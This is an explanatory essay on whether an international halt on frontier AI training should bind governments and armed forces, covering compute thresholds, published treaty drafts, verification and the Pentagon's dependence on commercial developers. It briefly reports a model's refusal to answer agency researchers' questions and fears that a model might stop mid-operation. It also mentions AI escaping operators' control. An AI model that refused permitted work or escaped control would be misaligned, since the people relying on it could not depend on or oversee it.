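# Should an international halt on AI training bind governments and militaries?

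## What is a training halt, and why does it matter whether governments are bound?

An international training halt is an agreement among states to stop training AI models above a set level of computation or capability. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several. The group proposing a "hardwired" pause, which two of its members explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, has about ten years in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) allows for decades. Drafters must also decide whom a halt binds. A treaty could cover only companies, since they train the best-known frontier models (the most capable models of their day). But ministries and armies can buy the same chips, and a government that saw a rival's companies stop would want to know whether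 the rival's army was still training models.

The question became pressing in the summer of 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that developers increasingly agreed that progress might soon need slowing and that no single company could risk slowing down alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Eleven days later, MeriTalk reported, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, and a senior Pentagon official rejected a slowdown as "unilateral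 disarmament". On 25 and 26 September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, according to the text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Experts cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a system for notifying incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), but no written statement after the talks mentioned this. None of the announced measures limits what anyone may train.

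A halt goes further than most of what people asked for that autumn. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Delaying the release of a finished model is an even weaker measure than pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats release delays separately from limits on inputs such as computing power, because capabilities keep growing inside the company during a delay. An army with early access could also keep using the model during that time.

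### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which software sets during training. In the pre-training stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data. The model predicts the next fragment, and the software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities and, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes, takes more money and time than any other stage.

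Post-training is further training of a model that already exists. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on selected examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A defence ministry could post-train someone else's model on classified documents at a fraction of the cost of training a new one from scratch.

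Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer an analyst's question, without changing its weights. A training halt would not restrict inference unless its drafters added a separate rule, so every ministry, company and army could keep using the models it had when the halt began.

In practice the stages overlap, and a treaty has to specify which ones it covers. According to UA.News, Anthropic continued smaller-scale internal research when it postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January. A halt that stopped only pre-training would still allow considerable progress through post-training. Reinforcement learning is also harder to identify, because much of it consists of the model producing attempts, which is inference. An inspector who sees chips generating text therefore can't rule out training from that alone.

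### Why limits fall on chips and computation

Capability is what people fear, but it shows only once a model exists and someone has tested it. The amount of computation in a training run is something a developer must plan beforehand and an inspector can estimate. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind these chips perform. The total for a run follows from four numbers:

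total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under six days, while 16 would take about five years. Coarser number formats can roughly halve both times. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban on new training at 10^24 FLOP, below their estimates for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

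They think such limits are enforceable because, unlike code and ideas, AI chips are expensive and specialised, few firms can make them, and frontier training takes thousands of them. However, most AI chips can do both training and inference, so enforcers must establish what the chips are doing as well as find them. The hardwired proposal would avoid this problem by switching production from today's chips to inference-only ones, which lack certain operations that training needs.

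In principle, a training limit set in FLOP can apply to an army as easily as to a company, because the calculation doesn't depend on who owns the hardware. The limit is harder to enforce on an army because inspectors would have to enter its data centres to check compliance.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation will not stop progress, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues accept this and add restrictions on research. Even a military laboratory that obeyed the cap could improve its models, and if its research were secret, other states would have trouble telling by how much.

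### What sets a halt off

A halt can begin on an agreed date or after a trigger, which is a capability or event that the parties have named in advance. The trigger determines when the limit on what developers may train starts to apply.

Recursive self-improvement is the obvious example of a trigger capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in November 2026 that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is the obvious example because of its speed. If each model builds a better one without waiting for human researchers, capabilities could advance faster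 than people can test and contain them, and a treaty that took months to react would be too late.

A treaty trigger needs a test that the parties can apply. "Fully autonomously" is a poor test as it stands, since human staff might still approve the budget or restart a crashed job. In its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggested capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, so those with good enough safeguards could continue. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it tracks general ability, so parties worried about one particular skill would need other tests as well.

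Either way, somebody has to test the model and report the result. If only companies have to report, and a military laboratory is the first to build a system that can design its successor, the trigger has occurred but the halt does not begin. Whether governments are bound therefore matters before the halt starts as well as during it.

### Three versions, tried on one ministry

Suppose a halt takes effect with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A week later, a member state's defence ministry wants to train a large general model on intelligence reports, intercepted messages and its war plans. It has 10,000 H100-equivalents on a military base and plans a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. The run would take about a month at the rate used above.

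A commercial-only halt binds companies but leaves government and defence programs free to continue. A defence ministry may train AI models without notifying anyone. If it lacks the engineers, it might hire an AI company whose own machines the halt has just idled. That work could count as either defence or commercial, depending on whether the treaty classifies training by who pays for it, who owns the chips or who carries it out. The ministry's lawyers would have every reason to prefer the reading that lets the training proceed.

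A comprehensive halt binds every actor under a state's jurisdiction, including the state itself and its armed forces. Under such a halt, the ministry must drop its training plan. It may keep using the models it already has, because inference is not training, but its government must satisfy other countries that 10,000 chips on a closed military base are not being used for training. That requires some form of outside checking, even though the base is closed to outsiders.

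A halt with permitted state uses keeps the comprehensive rule but lists AI activities that states may carry out. Suppose the list allows inference, a small amount of post-training, and the training of narrow models, which are built for one kind of task, such as recognising objects in radar images. The ministry may train its radar model and adapt an existing language model to its files, but the 10^25 run stays forbidden. The ministry might then rename the project, or split it into pieces that each fit an entry on the list. If the list also allowed "defensive" training, the ministry could describe the whole model, perhaps truthfully, as a tool for protecting networks. An inspector would have to find out what the chips are training and for what purpose, which is much harder than finding out whether they are training at all.

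The main reason to bind governments and militaries is that an AI system that escapes its operators' control is no safer for belonging to an army. Scher and colleagues argue that stopping the race needs coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". The case for exempting governments is largely political. They regard AI as a source of military strength, so they may refuse to sign a treaty that binds them, and a treaty that no major power signs would be ineffective.

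### Checking, believing and joining

Each version faces three tests: whether anyone can check compliance, whether rivals would believe that the halt was real, and whether states would join.

A halt can be verifiable without reassuring the governments that rely on it. If a halt covered only companies, inspectors might visit every company and find them all in compliance, but a rival government could accept those findings and still assume that training had moved to military bases. A government with good spies, on the other hand, may trust a halt even if its formal inspections are weak.

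A halt is hard to trust because the American lead over China is short. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk estimates six to seven. With so small a gap, one large hidden run could plausibly change who is ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and found no clear answer in Washington to how large a lead would be enough. Beijing is suspicious too. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace and also asked the United States to withhold advanced chips from China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

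Whether a state joins depends on what it has to give up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Finke expects governments to want a way out in case their view of AI changes, and warns that violations are more likely if an agreement preserves too little sovereignty.

These tests conflict, as in the case of the ministry's model. If the halt exempts the model, the ministry's government will sign more readily, but the rival will see 10,000 busy chips on a base it cannot enter and plan for the worst. If inspectors can enter the base, the rival may relax, but the ministry will have a strong reason to advise against signing. A state might also sign because checking is weak and it intends to cheat, which would be worse than not signing.

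The sharpness of the conflict depends on how much governments fear AI. Finke says states accepted inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. He assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit on AI would feel much the same. He may be right, but Trump was still calling the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, according to VOA. The treaty also has a weakness as a precedent for binding militaries, because its inspection duty falls on the states that gave up nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, kept their military programs out of the inspectors' reach.

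## How far do armed forces depend on commercial AI developers?

Companies trained all the leading AI models publicly known in late 2026, and armed forces bought or downloaded them. The American record is much better documented than the Chinese one, because lawsuits, senators and the trade press keep making Pentagon business public. Outsiders studying China rely mostly on procurement notices and research papers.

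### The Pentagon as a customer

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum that called military AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted the military to have vendors' newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made that speed a primary criterion for future purchases. For computing power, he planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into the sector. He also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend).

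The memorandum lists seven priority projects, including AI agents for battle management, combat simulation and a chatbot for all staff, but none to train a frontier model. A classified annex covers further initiatives and could include one, but a department with its own frontier model would have less reason to keep up with vendors' releases month by month.

The department launched the chatbot project, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million of its about three million staff had used it (Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*), and by early July almost 1.7 million had (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The department then added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September,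 more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon's top AI official said at an event covered by MeriTalk that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil.

Those numbers show how widely the tools have spread, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the department would lose without them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a paid chatbot at home replaced four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, although the department had claimed in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them.

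Classified networks are a better guide, since operations and intelligence run on them. On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on networks for secret and more sensitive data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, some firms had contracts while others were still settling details. The department did not disclose what it would pay. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or rent out data centres, so the military was relying on private firms for computing hardware as well as models.

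The terms of military AI contracts are mostly secret. Hegseth told officials in a memorandum to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how those limits fit with "any lawful use" without seeing the contracts.

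Allied forces buy from the same suppliers. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Maven, battlefield-analysis software from the American contractor Palantir, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. NATO's operations command also uses Maven. Poland's defence minister says Polish forces will keep the servers and data, but they will still need Palantir for the software.

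### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the American government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and its Claude model ran inside Maven, as Singh (2026) recounts in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reviewed the department's AI contracts, Claude was the only model available on its classified systems, according to iTnews. Michael found dozens of restrictions in the terms and worried that a model might "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke them.

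Anthropic insisted that its model not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and talks collapsed. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations against Anthropic under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

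The armed forces could not stop using Claude so quickly. According to a Washington Post report that Singh relays, Claude was still proposing targets in the war with Iran, through Palantir's software, while the exclusion was in force. If Anthropic ordered the military to stop, the administration planned to use government powers to keep access until it had a replacement. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other vendors, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Changing suppliers took the department more than six months, even though finished alternatives were on sale and it wanted badly to drop Anthropic. It ended up with more suppliers but still had no frontier model of its own.

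Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. A California judge ruled for the company on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The appeals judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August the California court struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second by two votes to one.

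The majority held that the law required no hostile intent, and accepted Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency as evidence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges also relied on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to push updates to it. Every commercial developer trains its own models, so a defence ministry could make much the same complaint about any of them. A ministry that takes the complaint seriously has a motive to train its own models.

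On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending on 20 November. The surviving designation binds defence contractors until a court or the department changes it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

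The break between Anthropic and the Defense Department was never complete. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, in the spring. By 1 December Anthropic had opened a newer version to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

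### What outsiders can document about China

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. In October 2025 Reuters described about a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek's models. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines 2,857 award notices for AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but private firms and universities also won contracts.

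Tenders and research papers show that Chinese military bodies want commercial models and have adapted at least a few. How widely units use them is guesswork, because a tender is only a request and a paper may describe a prototype that nobody fielded. Military use also doesn't prove that the developer cooperated. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an army can run them without signing a contract or telling the company. A State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but outsiders cannot check that from tenders.

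China's government also backs computing directly. In 2022 it approved a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", with eight national computing hubs, and local governments have supported many data centres. The number of centres is a poor guide to China's capacity for frontier training, because their chips may be unsuitable or too scattered. Beijing has strong legal powers over Chinese companies, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Given these powers, it could probably commandeer a developer's machines in a crisis, though there is no well-documented case of it doing so to train a frontier model.

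### Who owns the computing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the best-known count by owner, covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40 per cent to about 80 per cent over that period. The United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. The researchers estimate that the dataset captures only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and it would not include secret military systems. Corporate spending has been so heavy since then that the share held by governments and universities has probably shrunk further.

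Even a small share of computing can be large in absolute terms. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, owns El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Pilz and colleagues put its performance at 22 per cent of that of Colossus, the xAI system that led their ranking in March 2025 with 200,000 chips. El Capitan is therefore equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its peak performance, it could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 16 hours, and 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months. Its real rate might be lower, because its designers intended it for physics simulations.

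In October 2025 the department announced a larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. It would have roughly the computing power of 250,000 H100s, more than Colossus had in March 2025. Nvidia and Oracle are partners, so even this system depends on private suppliers. The laboratories' computers also feed into a platform that the administration is building under its Genesis Mission, a program for AI in science. Hegseth's memorandum directs the military to support and use that platform, so a treaty could not safely treat the laboratories as purely civilian.

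### Has any state trained a frontier model itself?

There is no public evidence that any armed force has trained a frontier model itself, but other public institutions have trained large models, and two of these passed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 with 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It used up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. In 2025 Swiss public universities trained Apertus on a public supercomputer with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither model matched the best commercial models of its day. A state can therefore breach a halt set at that limit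 long before it can match the leading commercial developers.

Secret programs are harder to rule out. Scher and colleagues judge that large secret state facilities for AI training probably do not exist yet. The Anthropic dispute supports this judgement for the United States, because if the Pentagon had a hidden equivalent of Claude, it would not have needed months to replace Claude or a plan to force access in wartime. Chinese tenders for DeepSeek's models are weaker evidence of the same for China, since one part of an army may not know what another part has. The judgement also dates from 2025, and a motivated state could make it obsolete by building such a facility.

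### How fast a state could start if companies stopped

If a halt bound companies but not governments, the United States could start a training run above 10^24 FLOP on its own computers within weeks, once it had assembled data and engineers. It could get useful results sooner by post-training a model whose weights it already held.

Reaching the frontier would be harder because the government lacks the leading companies' unpublished weights and training methods, as well as staff who know how to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips. Taking over a company's program would supply most of these at once, subject to the halt's rules for transferring its assets. If the staff cooperated, training could probably resume within a few months. They might not, since some of those who signed the July petition on pacing would presumably refuse to restart the race for the military.

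A state that had to build from nothing would need longer. xAI says it had the first 100,000 chips of Colossus running within 122 days in 2024, but it started with an existing factory building, ready access to Nvidia's chips and an experienced team. A ministry that had to find a site, buy the chips and obtain security clearances for its engineers would more plausibly take a year or two. China's legal powers might let it commandeer a developer more quickly, but it would have fewer chips. All these times are rough estimates, because no government has tried this.

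## How do published halt proposals treat government and military programs?

The wording of a halt would determine whether a government could lawfully resume training after its companies had stopped. Two published treaty drafts expressly bind states. Several other proposals ban an activity in general terms, leaving it unclear whether the ban covers an army. A few address only companies. The proposals differ even more on how to check an army's computers than on whom they bind.

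### What Scher and colleagues would require of a state

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published their draft in November 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*. They have since revised it. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so.

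Under Article IV, a state promises not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. The first promise covers ministries and armed forces, because they act for the state. The second covers companies, universities and everyone else. The article contains no military exemption.

The article caps training of a new model at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues added this rule because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those models, but states can still prevent large modifications. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, but smaller ones would not.

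The defence ministry in the earlier example, with its 10,000 H100-equivalents, would pass the 10^22 FLOP limit in about 42 minutes, the 10^23 limit in seven hours and the 10^24 limit in just under three days.

Before a run that needs approval, the state must give all the training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the computation to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present in person and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and the commentary lists classified data among the material the access rules should protect.

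If the ministry were American and its radar model needed 10^23 FLOP, the revised text would require a Chinese official to come onto the base, look at the code and sign off. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required much less of the ministry. Approval was automatic if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, and the agency shared information about declared runs only if it found a violation. The revised text passes that information to the American and Chinese governments. These changes would make the treaty far more reassuring to a rival but far harder for a general to accept.

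The technical body may also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Some of these could exceed 10^24 FLOP. Defence is not on the list, although "other activities" might include something like a model for planning supply routes.

The two versions differ on who controls these exceptions. In the earlier one, an exception needed the votes of two-thirds of a 15-member council, so ten governments could have granted one over American or Chinese objections. At first, the revised council has only two members, the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Neither country's military could therefore get a defence exception if the other country vetoed it. The two governments might well agree not to veto each other's exceptions.

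### Military chips under Articles V and VII

Article V covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within a state's jurisdiction, whoever owns it. Sixteen H100-equivalents is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI. Within 120 days the state must move these clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners may keep their chips.

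A commercial data centre could manage most of these conditions. For example, inspectors might have to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, and a state would have to give 14 days' notice and obtain approval before moving chips. An army with a cluster on a warship or at a forward headquarters could hardly comply, although the draft lets states report emergency moves for security reasons as soon as practicable. A register of locations would also give other states a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it would make the chips easier to disable if a member broke the agreement.

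Counting the chips is also a problem, because a register could be incomplete. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to help, because even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of what a registered cluster's chips are doing. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. The draft also allows for devices that would let the council switch chips off remotely. The United States and China would both have to agree to use such a device, but an army would still worry that someone might hack it.

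Paragraph 5 of the article lets the technical body vary the checks according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter. According to the commentary, intelligence agencies and militaries, for example, may not want any monitoring of their data centres, even those that do no AI work. Scher and colleagues maintain that someone would still have to verify that these sites were not doing dangerous AI work. They concede that having different rules might hurt the agreement if states saw them as unfair.

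Paragraph 3 limits this concession. If the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about a site, the operator must power off the chips and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. An army could therefore negotiate over the instruments on its base, but it could not cite secrecy to keep running unverified chips. The draft leaves the technical body to decide which instruments would give enough assurance at a classified data centre.

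### The American and Chinese vetoes

These rules are much weaker against the two strongest members than against everyone else. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to power off chips on their own bases. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both council members, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The consensus rule would apparently also let either one block a finding that it had broken the agreement. In the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority vote of the 15-member council could approve a challenge inspection.

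A state without a council seat has no such protection. If France joined without a seat, its defence laboratories would need American and Chinese approval for medium-sized runs, while French inspectors would have no say over American or Chinese runs. Scher and colleagues allow for a larger council and expect powerful states to join only if it suits their interests. This inequality between states looks like a bigger obstacle to getting other nuclear powers to sign than the question of fairness between sites, which their commentary raises.

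When the council approves a challenge inspection, the host must admit the team within 24 hours. The host and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

If the United States or China blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence. The draft commits both to verifying compliance independently, entitles them to everything the technical body collects, and forbids deliberate concealment from satellites and other remote sensing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that spies may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities, and hope that whistleblowers would report some of what spies miss. The draft's protections cover public officials and contractors who report concealed chips or prohibited training to the coalition or to another member state. Governments would have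 to promise not to prosecute them and to offer them asylum. An American officer who told Beijing about a secret training run could claim protection under the treaty. Most countries would have to rewrite their secrecy laws to permit this, and defence ministries might resist it even more than inspections.

As a last resort, Article XII allows a state with credible evidence of forbidden development to sabotage it with cyber operations, seize chips or use military force, against members as well as non-members. The state should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The council reviews such actions, but the state can begin without its permission. If both sides have nuclear weapons, the state would have a legal argument for attacking but would probably be afraid to do it.

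A state could not keep its military's chips by leaving the agreement either. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable every covered cluster in its territory. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. A large military power might keep its chips and challenge the others to act.

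They do not expect states to accept all of this at once. In one path they sketch, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then exchange confidential yearly disclosures about the capabilities, hardware and data-centre locations of high-consequence AI systems, but not their weights. Limits on training come only in the third stage. Military systems would presumably count as high-consequence, so armed forces might have to disclose some of their systems years before they had to stop training new ones.

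### An older draft that names the military

The plainest language is in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). The treaty would require each state to prohibit "civilian or military" development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, regardless of how much compute they need. The treaty has no exception for defence. Any developer or user of a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that it followed safety regulations, which might include outside audits.

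Miotti's cap of 10^24 FLOP covers the deployment, transfer, possession and use of models as well as their training, so an army would have to give up any model it already had above the cap. Few models were that large in 2023, but by late 2026 the cap would almost certainly have covered the Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same figure but leaves existing models in service, so armed forces would lose far less on the day it took effect.

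Miotti's verification provisions are thin by comparison. States would report the size and location of their own large concentrations of chips, accept in principle that verification must be able to detect secret facilities, and promise to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators. They would create an international agency through further talks. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto a response.

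The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for leaving inspections until later. As Scher and colleagues point out, it left the details to agreements between individual countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a defence ministry would have to endorse Miotti's treaty without knowing what inspectors could demand to see, and a rival would not know what it could learn from the inspections.

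Miotti's definition of a FLOP also has a loophole, because it counts only 32-bit operations. Under a literal reading, a ministry could train a very large model in the usual 16-bit arithmetic and record almost no FLOP. Scher and colleagues close the loophole by counting the total operations in the format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI and, in June 2026, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Such AI would be "able to overpower countries' national security institutions", according to Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*. If so, a military exemption would not help even the army that received it. A government that thinks its army could control such a system will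 see the exemption as an advantage, and a treaty's wording cannot settle that disagreement.

### Bans in general terms

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims in its first phase to prevent "anyone" from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique, describes the plan as relying on national agencies, oversight of companies and an international treaty for enforcement. It objects that the plan "mostly abstracts away from the messier issues of political enforcement and incentives". Military programs are a good example of those issues, because a national regulator may be able to shut down a company but would struggle to shut down a secret project ordered by its own president or party leadership. For such projects, enforcement would have to depend mostly on the treaty.

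The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every UN member to sign a treaty against training general models more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 weights, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency would have to approve training runs for models above a much smaller size, perhaps a billion weights. The plan leaves out narrow models, such as those that recognise cancer in images.

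PauseAI's proposal never mentions armed forces. It would allow the ministry's radar model. The planned general model would use exactly 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the computation limit, but the proposal would very probably still prohibit it because of its expected capabilities. To check compliance, PauseAI lists data-centre inspections, chip tracking, energy monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers, with no separate rules for secret sites. It also considers superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control, which would make little sense if governments could build it alone.

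A treaty that did not mention militaries would probably still bind them. International law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the conduct of the state, so a promise not to exceed a limit on training runs covers military runs unless the text excludes them. However, PauseAI's proposal is a policy outline, and defence ministries would have plenty of time to add an exclusion before any state signed a treaty.

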